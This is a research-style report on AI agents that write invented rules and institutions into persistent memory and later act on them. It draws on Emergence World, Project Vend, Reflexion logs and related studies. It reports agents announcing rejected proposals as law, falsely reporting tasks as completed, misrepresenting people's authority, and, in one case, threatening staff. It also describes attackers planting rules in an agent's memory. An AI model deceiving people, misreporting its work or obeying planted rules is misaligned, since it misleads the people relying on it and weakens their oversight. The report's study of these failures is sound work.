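# Confabulated norms and institutions in the persistent memory of language model agents

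## What a confabulated norm is, and how agents remember

A confabulated norm is a rule or institution that an AI agent records as agreed or in force, and later treats as settled, although no one agreed to it or enacted it. Suppose a software company runs a coding agent that keeps notes between sessions. The agent finishes a routine fix, finds the line "all changes need two approvals" in its notes, and holds the fix back until two people approve it. Nobody at the company made that rule. The closest thing to it in the earlier sessions is that two colleagues once happened to look at the same change. The agent wrote the line itself some weeks earlier, but nothing in the line shows who wrote it or when.

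Few studies address invented norms directly, and most of the relevant work is in preprints from 2026. Much of it concerns other false memories, such as wrong notes about a task, and some of the rest comes from logs of simulated societies such as the town Emergence World. Readers therefore need fairly strict definitions to tell which findings apply to invented norms and which concern something similar.

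### The agent and its memory

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions in a loop. The model reads a task, calls a tool (to run a command or search a file, for example), reads the result and chooses the next action. The model itself keeps nothing from one session to the next. It has only the information stored in its weights during training and the text in its context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once. Persistent memory lets the agent save text or data in one session and read it in later ones. The memory store can be private or shared with other agents and people.

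Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, a survey of the field, describes this as a cycle of writing, managing and reading, and puts it into two equations:

aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ)

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

At step t the agent receives an input x. A reading function R retrieves entries that look relevant to x from the store M, and the model π uses them and its current goals g to pick an action a. An update function U then changes the store, using the input, the action, the feedback o from the environment and any reward signal r. In a well-built system, U not only adds entries but also summarises them, merges duplicates, resolves contradictions and deletes. U adds the line about two approvals to the store, and weeks later R retrieves it and it influences the agent's action. Neither equation has a term for whether an entry is true, and since each feeds the other, one bad write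 can, as Du warns, pollute the store for many steps.

Consolidation is the step in the cycle where memory software turns raw text into stored entries by extracting, merging or summarising it. Du gives a harmless example in which a user corrects a date format on three separate days and the software stores an entry saying that the user prefers day before month. The same kind of step can turn "two people reviewed this change" into "changes need two reviewers", a rule nobody made. Du considers consolidation fragile and hard to validate.

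Memory stores differ in how much of the original event they keep. An event log (episodic memory, a term borrowed from psychology) holds individual messages, tool calls and observations, usually with times. Self-written summaries hold the agent's interpretation of those events, and they lose real rules as easily as they pick up false ones. Du illustrates this with a hypothetical agent that is told never to call the production database directly. The instruction survives one round of summarising but is gone by the third.

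Agents also read shared files and rule lists as guidance on how to behave. More than 60,000 open-source projects use *AGENTS.md*, a common format for such files. It is ordinary text with no required fields, so people don't have to record who adopted a rule or when. According to *How Claude remembers your project*, by the AI company Anthropic, its coding agent Claude Code has instruction files written by people and an "auto memory" written by the agent. Both load at the start of every session, though the agent's notes load only up to a size limit. The agent sometimes writes instruction files too. A user can ask it to add a line, and a setup command has it draft the whole file, including any project conventions it discovers in the code.

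According to that documentation, the agent saves, among other things, decisions that it cannot derive from the code or its history, so nobody can check those decisions against the code. The software also deletes old session transcripts after a set period but keeps the memory files, so a rule can outlast the conversation that would show whether anyone made it. Anthropic describes both kinds of file as "context, not enforced configuration". The model reads them and tries to comply, but no mechanism compels it. A real rule and an invented one therefore have much the same status when the agent reads them.

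*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) argues that persistence lets old records authorize new actions. A summary from months ago can override fresh evidence because the retrieval step ranks it higher. The paper proposes six questions to ask of any stored item, and three matter most here: what permits the item to influence an action (authority), which people, tasks and times it covers (scope), and which source and transformations produced it (provenance). The line in the example has wide scope and, in practice, full authority, but no provenance. Ding and colleagues coded 435 works and found that the literature concentrates more on accumulating and retrieving stored state than on governing it.

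### Norms, institutions and conventions

A norm is a rule about what members of a group must, may or must not do. Setman and Kelly (2020) give much the same definition and add that a norm can guide behaviour without being written down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes social norms as informal and unplanned, and reports the view that people cannot simply revise them on purpose, as they can laws or institutional rules. In this report, "norm" also covers formal rules, because agents rarely distinguish formal from informal rules in their notes.

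Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) set a more demanding condition in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*. They call a behaviour normative when a widespread, customary pattern of approval and disapproval encourages it. They also separate explicit norms, which people can state as rules, from implicit ones, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation. Text memory mostly contains the explicit kind. On their account, the line about two approvals is a false report that a norm exists on the day the agent writes it, because nobody yet approves or disapproves of anyone for following or breaking it. This report uses "confabulated norm" as shorthand for that kind of false report.

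An institution is a lasting arrangement of rules, offices or procedures, such as a council, a charter or a voting rule. Philosophers use the term "status function" for a role that a thing can perform only because people accept that it has that role, and *Conventions and Status Functions* ties this acceptance to a special kind of convention. A note that "the review board decides on exceptions" therefore doesn't create a review board by itself, though it may still lead an agent to wait for the board's decision.

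A convention is a regularity that people follow because they expect others to follow it, with or without an explicit agreement. The standard account, which goes back to the philosopher David Lewis, concerns groups. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) argues that a single individual can have conventions too, as arbitrary habits that coordinate past and future selves. An agent with notes fits this description well. If one session saves its drafts in a certain folder and notes the location, and the next session looks there, the two have coordinated, even if the team never agreed on the folder. An agent can therefore have a legitimate convention with itself, but it makes a mistake when it records that private habit as something the team decided.

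### Three tests

An entry in memory is a candidate for the label if it meets three conditions.

1. *It claims collective standing.* The wording presents the rule as one that a group adopted or that binds its members: "we agreed", "team policy", "all changes need". A note such as "ask for a second review when unsure" does not qualify.
2. *No enactment record supports it.* An enactment record is the log, vote table or instruction that shows whether a rule was adopted, by whom and when.
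3. *The agent later relies on it.* It acts on the entry, cites it to others or enforces it against them.

The condition about records is hard to apply, because a missing record is good evidence of invention only where someone kept complete records. If the software has already deleted the transcripts, the two-approvals line should be called "unsupported", which is a weaker claim than "invented". Reliance is also hard to establish, since an agent might hold back a change for reasons unrelated to its notes. Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) deal with this in *The Memory Trap* by running the same task in fresh sessions with and without the memory and comparing what the agent does. Their notes grew out of real user requests, so the results are not about invented norms, but the same comparison would work just as well for them.

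These three conditions are not enough, because a false rule that an attacker slipped into the notes would meet them. Confabulation also requires that the agent produced the false account itself, without intent to deceive. A reader can determine this from an entry's provenance, but not from its wording.

### What a confabulated norm is not

Six other things can leave an agent waiting for two approvals, or telling someone else to.

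| Case | Example | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| One-off hallucination | Asked about review policy, a model answers "two approvals"; the session ends and the agent saves nothing | No entry exists for a later session to rely on |
| Lie | An agent with orders to delay a release tells a colleague that policy demands two approvals, though its own notes record no such policy | The agent's statement contradicts what it has on record |
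| Planted norm | An attacker hides "team policy: two approvals, one from this account" in a document, and the agent copies it into its notes | Someone else made up the rule on purpose |
| Outdated rule | The team adopted two approvals in March and dropped them in June; the agent's note dates from April | An enactment record exists, and the memory lacks the repeal |
| Honest misreading | The handbook requires "approval from the reviewers", and the agent notes down two | A real rule exists, and its wording allows the reading |
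| Custom without a vote | For a year everyone has waited for two approvals and grumbled at those who did not | The practice is real, though no one enacted it |

A confabulated norm differs from a hallucination in being stored, so a hallucination can become a confabulated norm once the agent saves its answer. Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) make the same distinction in *Honest Lying*. They examined logs of agents that write themselves a short reflection after each failed attempt at a household task in a text simulation. In one case the task was to put a cool mug in the coffee machine, but all 14 reflections were about a tomato and a microwave, even though the simulation presented the correct task at every restart. This is a false memory of a task, not a norm, and the model was the old GPT-3.5 Turbo. When Dixit and colleagues repeated the runs with GPT-4o mini, this kind of confusion about the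 task disappeared.

A fiction confined to a single prompt can improve a model's performance. Taveekitworachai, Abdullah and Thawonmas (2024), in *Large Language Models are Null-Shot Learners*, told models to use an "Examples" section that did not exist. Several models of the time scored higher on some tasks as a result, while GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini Pro sometimes pointed out that the section was missing. Nothing carried over to a later session, so no false memory arose.

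Liang and colleagues study a case between planted and confabulated norms, in which nobody attacks the agent and the note is based on a real instruction. They write sc(H) for the situations in which the agent's history H warrants a rule, and sc(m) for the situations that the stored memory m covers. The note overreaches whenever sc(m) contains situations outside sc(H). Users in their experiments told agents to stop asking for confirmation during small coding chores. Across five models, 69 to 94% of the resulting notes stated a standing rule, and a rating scheme judged 93% of 599 notes to be broader than the instruction. One can treat the confabulated norm as the limiting case in which sc(H) is empty, meaning that the history does not warrant the rule in any situation. Liang and colleagues point out that a filter for malicious content will not catch the notes they study, because the notes contain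 none, and the same is true of confabulated norms.

Misreading a norm can also turn into inventing one. *NormGym* (2026) tests whether models can infer a norm from social interaction, and a judge compares each model's final belief with the true norm. GPT-5.6 Sol stated fewer rules than the other models and got a larger share of them right, but only 34% of its rules were correct or partly correct. Many of the other rules were spurious. The most common spurious rules concerned zones or regions, which made up 41% of Claude Opus 5's spurious rules. These are invented norms, but the result doesn't show whether an agent would save them and obey them in a later session.

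The absence of a vote proves little by itself about whether a custom exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of social conventions says that they can arise and persist without anyone convening. A note that reads "people here wait for two approvals" can be checked against what people do, and a year of consistent behaviour makes it true. The same behaviour would not make the note true if it read "the team voted for two approvals", because the vote never took place.

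### The word "confabulation"

The term "confabulation" comes from clinical medicine. In *Confabulation*, Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024) cite a medical definition in which a patient "generates a false memory without the intention of deceit". They also cite research suggesting that healthy people do something similar when they reconstruct everyday events. Psychologists connect this with source monitoring, the ability to tell where a memory came from and, in particular, whether one observed something or imagined it. Dixit and colleagues base their use of the word on a failure of source monitoring in which the mind mistakes something it produced for something it observed.

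An agent's notes can create a similar confusion, because something the manager said and something the agent concluded can end up in the same file as the same sort of sentence, with no mark to distinguish them. A person with faulty source monitoring has trouble using cues to where a memory came from, whereas the agent's software may never have stored such cues, though a programmer can add a field for them.

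Researchers still disagree about whether the word "confabulation" belongs in computing. Sui and colleagues describe three reasons its defenders give for preferring it to "hallucination": it does not suggest that a model has sensory experiences; it is more considerate of people with mental illness and implies no intent to harm; and it describes something that happens in ordinary memory as well as in disease. Critics answer that it still likens a program to a patient and carries the unwanted associations of that comparison. Many computing papers use the two words interchangeably, which makes the distinction much less useful in practice.

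Sui and colleagues recast confabulation as an impulse to tell a coherent story, which they consider potentially useful. Their evidence, which is uneven, is that text labelled as hallucinated scores higher on a measure of how story-like it is. On one dataset of ChatGPT output, the averages were 0.655 for hallucinated text and 0.638 for true text, a small gap compared with the spread within each group. The gap was wider on another dataset, 0.620 against 0.518, but people wrote those responses. Defining confabulation as storytelling would also leave out the feature that matters for memory, which is that the agent keeps the false account and goes back to it.

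Dixit and colleagues build persistence into their concept, but their working measure is crude. It counts a reflection as confabulated if it fails to mention the task's target object, so vague notes count along with false ones. For norms, "confabulated" is most defensible as a description of records and behaviour. Used this way, it implies nothing about what, if anything, the model experiences, and one can check "without intent to deceive" by confirming that the logs contain no instruction to mislead and no entry showing that the agent had a record of the truth.

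## Cases recorded in long-running agents

Agents that ran for days or weeks have announced rejected proposals as law, prepared a welcome for a member who did not exist and recorded a meeting that never took place. Most of these cases come from one simulated town, and none shows every step of a confabulated norm, from an invented entry in memory to an action that depends on it. For some, nobody has published what the agent had stored. Others concern an event rather than a rule, and in a few the agent may have lied.

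### How Emergence World works

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) describe a town where language-model agents act continuously, without resets. They ran five copies of the town for 15 days each, with ten agents per copy. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini each drove all the agents in one copy, and the fifth, the Mixed world, combined the four models. Every copy had the same agent roles, map of some 40 locations, starting resources and catalogue of more than 120 tools. Agents had to earn credits to buy energy, and they died if their energy ran out.

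Each agent has three memory systems: an episodic memory, which the software writes automatically and the agent can search; diaries, which hold the agent's own periodic summaries; and relationship state, which stores levels of trust and labels for other agents, such as collaborator or rival. At every turn the software assembles a new prompt that includes stored memories and compressed summaries of past experiences and conversations. The prompt also includes the agent's "soul", a set of core beliefs that override all other context. An invented rule could enter at any of these points. If an agent saved one to its soul, the rule would in principle outrank any memory that contradicted it, though Akkil and colleagues report no case of this.

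To make a rule, an agent drafts a proposal at the town hall and the others vote. A proposal passes with 70% of the votes. The town starts with a constitution of five articles, which agents can amend the same way. The first article applies the 70% to all agents and counts the proposer as a vote in favour, so a proposal in a town of ten needs six more votes. Elsewhere, Akkil and colleagues describe the voters as the eligible agents who are present. The two descriptions can give different results when some agents are absent, so an agent could in good faith count a proposal as passed when the town hall counted it as failed.

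A separate language-model agent, the town hall administrator, runs this process unseen by the residents. It reviews each proposal and updates its status: under review, awaiting vote, passed, rejected or implemented. When a proposal passes, the administrator carries it out, which can mean amending the constitution, registering a new tool, or creating or removing an agent. The software also logs every vote, memory write and tool call in a database as it happens. This log and the proposal statuses both record what was enacted, but a language model maintains the statuses and can get them wrong.

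The published figures come from one representative run per world. Akkil and colleagues ran each set-up several times and found that each world followed a similar overall course, but they don't say whether any particular false claim recurred. They chose cheaper models because running ten agents for 15 days is expensive, and acknowledge that flagship models might behave differently.

All six authors work for Emergence AI, which Fortune (2026) describes as an enterprise AI startup. Barkley (2026) adds that the company helps small businesses build applications with AI, in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, an article on a later edition of the simulation. The company ends its announcement of the study by arguing that future autonomous systems need "formally verified safety architectures". Its commercial interest in striking stories about agents that ordinary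 safeguards fail to contain is a reason to prefer its logs to its summaries.

### Rejected proposals announced as law

In the Mixed world, an agent named Flora announced "Article 15 is ACTIVE", although the town's table of proposals listed the article as rejected. Flora ran on Gemini 3 Flash, and its assigned role, resource strategist, was to push proposals that change how credits move and to lobby other agents before votes. The Mixed world added 15 articles to the original five by the end of the run, so an Article 15 would not have sounded strange to an agent that had not checked the table.

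In the same world, an agent claimed that a proposal had passed when the town hall had rejected it 37 hours earlier. The agent had voted on the proposal, so it knew the proposal existed, but it may not have known the outcome, because an agent can vote and leave before the count is complete.

Both claims meet the first two tests for a confabulated norm, because each asserts a decision by the whole town and the town's enactment record, its table of proposals, contradicts it. The third test, later reliance on the claim, is unresolved because Akkil and colleagues do not report whether any other agent changed its behaviour as a result. They also do not report what either agent had in memory when it spoke.

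It is also unclear whether the agents intended to deceive. Akkil and colleagues classify the first claim as deception and the second as misinformation, which they define as spreading claims known to be false. They checked the claims against the database, which can show that a claim was false but not that the agent had the correct information. In another of their examples of deception, a transfer failed for lack of funds, and two seconds later an agent named Genome announced that it had sent the credit. Genome may have lied, or it may have announced the expected result without processing the error message.

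Akkil and colleagues checked in one case whether an agent's claim was an honest mistake. An agent in the Grok world kept saying that it was dying for lack of energy while it held about 15 credits, which it never used to recharge. They rule out an outdated prompt as the cause because the claims continued over time. They report no similar check for Article 15.

Flora had a plausible motive to lie. Every agent has a need called influence, which it can replenish by getting proposals accepted, and Flora's role gave it further reason to want its economic measures in force. An honest mistake is also plausible, because an agent that has campaigned for an article may have many memories of the campaign and none of the result. Someone with the full logs could check whether the text Flora received before it spoke included the rejection. If it did, deception is much more likely, though a model can overlook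 something in its prompt.

### A welcome for a member who never existed

The third episode lasted longer and involved more agents. After deaths reduced the Mixed world's population, the agents discussed recruiting replacements. They rejected or abandoned several early drafts. A later proposal, "The Seventh Node: Lux v1.07 (Metabolic Auditor)", was meant to add a new agent, and the town hall marked it as implemented. No agent named Lux ever joined. The logs contain no call to the tool that creates agents, and Lux does not appear in the list of characters, the votes or the action log.

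The survivors spent several days preparing for Lux. They drew up a Seventh Node Welcome Protocol, which the town hall also marked implemented, and a Chronicles Restoration Act with duties to preserve the town's founding history and archive. Kade and Lovely, the two agents that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, published a letter telling Lux that its arrival would improve the group's Byzantine fault tolerance (the ability to reach agreement even if some members fail or lie) by raising its membership from three to four. This was a sensible argument, because in the standard theory four is the smallest group that can cope with one such member. Agents also added a tool named after Lux, *lux_v107_audit*, to the town's registry and used it three times.

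The administrator made the original error. It was supposed to create the agent once the proposal had passed, but it recorded the proposal as implemented without creating it. Akkil and colleagues do not explain why. The administrator may have taken the audit tool to be the proposed agent, since the names match, or it may have reported success without doing anything.

The survivors had better grounds for what they did. The proposal was officially marked as complete, and they prepared for the result. Someone who clears a desk for a new colleague listed as hired in the company records hasn't confabulated anything. The survivors' letter was also consistent with the list of the town's residents in each agent's prompt. They could see from the list that Lux was not there, and the letter treated Lux as someone who had yet to arrive. They can be faulted mainly for not asking, as the days went by, why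 a proposal marked "implemented" had produced no agent.

Akkil and colleagues describe Lux as a prospective member that never appeared when they discuss population, but in their audit of false claims they list a claim about Lux as the fabrication of a nonexistent agent and count it as misinformation. They do not name the agent that made the claim or quote it. If that agent relied on the administrator's status, "fabrication" is the wrong word, because the agent made an honest mistake based on a false record.

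The town therefore stored a false completion, which is a record that someone has finished a task when they have not. The welcome protocol was a real measure, and only the member it was meant for was missing. Lux does not fit the definition of a confabulated norm very well, because an enactment record existed, although it was wrong.

The case also exposes a weakness in the second test. If a language model writes the enactment record, someone has to check the record against another source, here the list of characters. The two rejected proposals raise the same problem, because the administrator also assigns the status "rejected". That status can be checked by recounting the individual votes, which the software stored separately.

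### What "shared hallucination" means in the Gemini world

Akkil and colleagues label the all-Gemini world "shared hallucination with sustained conflict". They apply this label when a world's population survives and communicates a great deal, violations accumulate throughout the run, and the agents maintain elaborate shared stories that nobody can ground in the verifiable state of the world. They assigned the labels themselves, using criteria they call intentionally coarse, and chose the single label that best fit each world's final condition. They had not yet reported agreement with a second rater.

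The label "shared hallucination" describes the whole Gemini world and does not identify any particular false rule. That world also had working institutions. Its agents voted regularly, disagreed reasonably often and added 12 articles to the constitution, and an observer could confirm all of this from the records. Someone who heard only the label might wrongly dismiss those articles as invented.

The published examples give little detail about what the agents' stories contained. Claims that nobody could verify came only from the Gemini and Mixed worlds. Akkil and colleagues mention one of these, an agent's boast that it had rewritten the ledger, which no tool in the town can do. They regard such statements as bluffs, and this one concerns the ledger rather than what members must do.

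The prompt may have encouraged this kind of storytelling. It included an instruction for every agent to live, explore and evolve, and a statement that there were many secrets to uncover "in Emergence World and beyond". Agents that respond with a grand shared narrative might be playing along with the premise. Parts of that narrative would become false memories if the agents stored them as fact and relied on them later.

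A story that several agents keep up for days is likely to leave traces in their diaries, memories and public posts, so the Gemini logs are a good place to look for confabulated norms. Akkil and colleagues do not report searching the logs for them. Until someone does, the label is weak evidence that Gemini agents invented any rules.

### Mira's vote for its own removal

Several news outlets reported another episode from Emergence World, in which an agent named Mira voted for its own deletion. In some retellings, Mira had invented the rule under which it voted. If that were true, this would be an extreme case of a confabulated norm, because an agent would have ended its own existence under a rule that did not exist.

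Emergence AI's May 2026 announcement, *EMERGENCE WORLD*, supports only part of the story. It reports that Mira cast the decisive vote for its own removal after governance and its relationships had broken down. In its diary, Mira described the vote as "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". The announcement does not mention a removal law, either drafted or invented.

Tech Monitor places the episode in the Mixed world and reports that Mira also voted to remove its partner after both had turned to arson. According to SAN's *Researchers put chatbots in a simulation*, the partner was Flora, the agent that made the announcement about Article 15. ThePrint quotes *The Guardian* as saying that other agents, worried about the pair's behaviour, had drafted an "agent removal act" on their own initiative. In that account, Mira used an existing procedure that other residents had written.

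Akkil and colleagues do not describe the episode, but they do describe how removal works. An agent can die by a governance vote, and the administrator removes the agent when the proposal passes. Mira and the others therefore did not need a special removal act, because they could have removed Mira by an ordinary vote under the town's actual rules.

This makes the invented-rule version less plausible, but it remains unclear whether an agent removal act existed and whether the town had adopted it by the time Mira voted. The text of the proposal, the votes and whatever Mira had stored about the rule would settle both questions. Akkil and colleagues state that they are releasing the logs, but a June 2026 copy of the project's GitHub page, Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, still listed the tool-call data as "coming soon". In the diary entry, the only stored item the company quotes, Mira gives a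 reason for the vote but cites no rule.

### A shopkeeper's invented meeting

Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published in June 2025, provides better evidence about memory than the cases from simulated towns. It describes how an agent nicknamed Claudius, based on Claude Sonnet 3.7, ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Claudius chose stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack. It had tools for keeping notes because the shop's full history would not fit in its context window. Staff from Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, did the physical work.

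On 31 March 2025, Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with someone named Sarah at Andon Labs, but no such person existed. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find other restocking services. Overnight it claimed to have signed the original contract at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the address of the cartoon family in *The Simpsons*. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that a language model cannot wear clothes or make deliveries, Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff.

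The false memory appeared after Claudius noticed that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes then described a meeting with Anthropic security that never took place. According to the notes, Claudius learned at the meeting that someone had modified it, as a joke, to believe it was a real person. Claudius repeated this explanation to employees, stopped claiming to be human and went back to running the shop.

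Anthropic found the false entry in Claudius's notes, knew that the meeting had not happened, and could see Claudius offer the entry as an explanation. The published accounts of Article 15 and the 37-hour claim lack these kinds of details. However, the entry is a false memory of an event, not a confabulated norm. Claudius may have based the meeting on its attempts to contact security earlier that day, though Anthropic does not claim to know what caused the episode. The company also notes that parts of the set-up were deceptive, such as telling Claudius that it was communicating by email when it was using Slack.

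Two smaller incidents in the same shop involved something closer to a rule. For a time, Claudius instructed customers to send payments to a Venmo account that it had hallucinated, though Anthropic does not say whether the account details came from the agent's notes. In the other, Claudius did not keep to a real decision. After an employee questioned the discount for Anthropic staff, who made up nearly all of the shop's customers, Claudius announced a plan to get rid of discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

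### An election that nobody held

The shop's second phase produced a false claim about a vote and an office. Anthropic's follow-up post from December 2025, *Project Vend*, covers this phase, when Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Anthropic had decided to give Claudius a manager, another agent with the title of CEO, and Claudius held a vote on the manager's name.

An employee named Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". A second employee then claimed that their entire part of the organisation had voted for it, and Claudius accepted this without evidence. When the second employee proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected CEO of the business. The people overseeing the project had to give the post to Seymour Cash, the agent they had already chosen for it.

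An employee supplied the false claim about the block of votes, which resembles a planted norm, although the staff were testing the agent and enjoying themselves. The election came largely from Claudius, which, by Anthropic's account, seems to have confused choosing a name for the CEO with choosing the CEO. The actual vote was on a name and gave Mihir no office. Anthropic does not report whether Claudius saved the result in its notes, so readers cannot tell whether it would have deferred to Mihir in a later session.

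Real rules in the shop sounded much like the invented ones. Seymour Cash, the CEO, told Claudius in a message that all financial decisions required CEO approval. On another occasion, Claudius tried to hire an employee as a security officer at $10 an hour, and a colleague told it that it had no authority to employ anyone. Claudius withdrew the offer and added that the CEO would have to approve the hire anyway, which Cash's message supported.

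### Self-appointment and false completion

AI Village, run by the British non-profit AI Digest, is a long-running project in which agents from different companies work together. The magazine Shaastra describes 15 agents testing a video game they had built. When a GPT agent struggled to reach the next level, a DeepSeek agent appointed itself to a role. Openly taking on a role is not confabulation, but if that agent or another later noted that "the team appointed DeepSeek", the note would record a collective decision that never took place. Checking whether this happened would require comparing the messages from that day with what the agents later wrote in their memories.

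False reports of completion like the one behind Lux also occur outside simulated towns. *Agents of Chaos*, a red-teaming study of agents with tools, describes agents that reported success on tasks they had not completed. One agent reported that it had deleted confidential information while the underlying data remained accessible. The study also finds that agents misrepresent people's intentions and authority. These are mainly false reports about actions and people, not invented norms, but they can lead to invented norms if an agent stores them. A note that reads "the owner approved this" can become the basis for a supposed permission, much as the administrator's "implemented" became the basis for a welcome protocol.

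An outsider can also plant a norm by editing a rules document that an agent consults. A complete edit history of the document will include the outsider's change, whereas a rule that the agent confabulated can be traced back only to the agent's own writing.

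## How an agent comes to write down a rule nobody made

A false rule can get into an agent's notes in at least four ways. The agent may remember a proposal as a decision. It may explain a failure wrongly and store the explanation as a general rule. It may invent a rule because a question or form presupposes one. Or it may write rules because its role calls for official prose, which usually contains many of them. Researchers have run experiments on wrong explanations and on questions with false premises, but almost never about norms. The first and last routes are conjecture, supported by a few suggestive episodes but no controlled test.

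### A proposal remembered as a decision

Suppose someone at the software company proposes requiring two approvals for every change. The coding agent drafts the text, answers objections and revises the wording over several sessions, until its notes contain a dozen entries about the proposal. The team then drops the idea in one line of a chat that the agent never reads. Weeks later, the agent searches its notes for "approval" and finds the drafts, but no record that the team dropped the idea.

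A typical retrieval step does not correct this. Du describes a design that ranks memories by recency, relevance to the current query and importance, which the agent itself scores. A rejected proposal that the agent worked on for days can score well on relevance and importance, and the formula has no term for how the vote went. The mistake can also happen earlier, if a summary turns "we discussed requiring" into "we require".

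The Article 15 announcement in Emergence World may have come about this way, or it may have been a lie. Nobody seems to have published a controlled test, though one would be easy to run. Researchers could give two copies of an agent the same debate over a proposed rule, have the rule rejected in one copy and adopted in the other, and then ask a fresh session of each which rules are in force.

### A wrong explanation stored as a rule

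Many agents write notes when they fail. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) describes a well-known design for this with three components. An actor attempts the task, and an evaluator scores the attempt. A self-reflection model then reads the attempt, the score and the earlier reflections, and writes a short diagnosis with advice for the next try. The software adds the diagnosis to memory, which usually holds one to three reflections, and the actor starts again with those reflections in its prompt. The model's weights never change. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, an agent with this design eventually completed 130 of 134 tasks.

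The method depends on the agent diagnosing its failure correctly, and one published example shows how a wrong diagnosis can go unnoticed. The task was to examine a mug with a desk lamp. The agent found both on desk 1 and picked up the mug, then walked to desk 2 and tried to switch on a lamp that wasn't there. In its reflection, it blamed the order of its search and planned to find the lamp first and the mug second. It also recorded that the lamp was on desk 1. On the next trial, it went to desk 1, took the mug and switched on the lamp. It succeeded because it knew where the lamp was, but Shinn and colleagues present the advice about order as the insight. If an agent stored "always find the lamp before the object", the rule would be false, but the success would appear to confirm it.

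Reflection without good evidence can also make an agent's results worse. On 50 hard programming problems, GPT-4 solved 60% without reflection, 68% with reflection and tests it wrote itself, and 52% with reflection but no tests. Shinn and colleagues think the agent damaged working code because it couldn't tell whether its program already worked.

A wrong diagnosis becomes a confabulated norm when the agent also attributes it to a group. Suppose the company's system rejects a merge without giving a reason, and the agent guesses that the change needed a second approval. A colleague happens to approve it before the next attempt, the merge goes through, and the agent writes "team policy: two approvals". In fact, the first attempt failed because of a server fault, which cleared before the second. No experiment has isolated the step from explaining a failure to attributing a rule to the team.

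### Measuring repeated false reflections

Dixit and colleagues looked in old Reflexion logs for false reflections that kept coming back. The logs covered all 134 ALFWorld environments, with up to 15 trials each, and the model was GPT-3.5 Turbo. In 50 environments the agent failed at least once and wrote a reflection. To find the cases in which it had stopped learning, they defined the Reflection Repetition Rate (RRR) for a memory M that holds the reflections r₀ to rₙ:

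RRR = |{rᵢ : i ≥ 1, and sim(rᵢ, rⱼ) ≥ 0.85 for some j < i}| / (|M| − 1)

The numerator counts the reflections that nearly copy an earlier one, and the denominator counts every reflection after the first. The function sim compares two strings character by character and returns a number between 0 and 1. If the rate is at least 0.5, the memory counts as "frozen".

Take four reflections by the coding agent after four failed merges:

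- r₀: "The merge failed because changes need two approvals."
- r₁: "The merge failed because all changes need two approvals."
- r₂: "A test timed out before the merge."
- r₃: "The merge failed because changes need two approvals."

r₁ differs from r₀ by one short word, so their similarity is about 0.96. r₃ is an exact copy of r₀, and only r₂ is new. Two of the three later reflections are near-copies, so the rate is 2/3, or about 0.67, and the memory is frozen. The result would be the same if the team really did require two approvals, because the formula measures how much the reflections repeat, not whether they are true.

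Dixit and colleagues found frozen memory in 16 of the 50 environments. Those 16 took 7.6 trials on average, compared with 1.5 for the rest. To check whether the reflections were false as well as repetitive, the researchers searched them for the object each task was about. None of the 121 reflections in the frozen environments mentioned it. In some, the agent had replaced the whole task, as with the tomato and the microwave. In others, it remembered the right destination but the wrong object.

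To test whether frozen memory was just a symptom of hard tasks, Dixit and colleagues ran the 16 environments again and wiped the agent's memory before every trial. The agent solved two of them on the first trial, where it had previously taken seven and eight. It did not solve the other 14 within the limit of ten trials. They conclude that memory had held the agent back in the two, and that the model could not solve the other 14 with or without memory.

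The remedy gives part of the diagnosis to a small program instead of the model. The program reads the log of the failed attempt, picks out every action that got the reply "Nothing happens" and any action the agent kept repeating, and puts these into the reflection prompt next to the task description. The share of reflections that mentioned the right object rose from 0 to 86% (134 of 156), the average repetition rate fell from 0.64 to 0.10, and the agent solved 3 of the 16 environments. With a milder remedy, which required the agent to quote the failed step on its own, it solved only the same two environments as with the memory wipe.

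### How far to trust these results

All of this concerns false memories of tasks. Even for those, the numbers are weaker than they look.

The measure counts a reflection as confabulated when it fails to name the object. This matters most when evaluating the remedy, because the new prompt prints the task and tells the model to name the exact objects involved. Any rise in reflections that name the object is therefore partly due to the model following this instruction.

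Repetition is an unreliable sign of falsehood too. In the repeat runs with GPT-4o mini, all 142 reflections named the right object, yet Dixit and colleagues measured an average repetition rate of 0.53, high enough to count as frozen. The repetition formula also divides by zero when an environment has only one reflection. Environments outside the frozen group averaged 1.5 trials, so about half of them or more probably had only one reflection. The reported correlation of 0.808 between repetition and trials needed therefore depends on the value assigned to those environments.

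The baseline has a more serious problem. According to the text, the agent solved none of the 16 frozen environments within ten trials under ordinary Reflexion, but the results table lists between 2 and 14 trials for each, and fewer than ten for 12 of them. The table is probably right, because its 16 values add up to 121, exactly the number of reflections, as one would expect if the agent wrote one after each failure and stopped when it succeeded. If so, the original agent solved ten of the 14 environments that supposedly exceeded the model's ability, even with its false reflections. Those reflections may have helped in ways that the object check misses, or the newer runs may differ from the old ones for some other reason. Either way, solving three environments is not an improvement on the original logs, and the evidence that memory caused harm is limited to two environments.

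The comparison across four benchmarks has a fault of its own:

| Benchmark | Feedback to the agent | Cases classed as frozen | Figure given as average RRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, household chores | Pass or fail | 16 of 50 | 0.64 |
| WebShop, online shopping | Pass or fail | 55 of 67 | 0.83 |
| HotpotQA, questions needing several facts | Pass or fail | 46 of 100 | 0.059 |
| HumanEval, programming | Results of individual tests | 4 of 23 | 0.59 |

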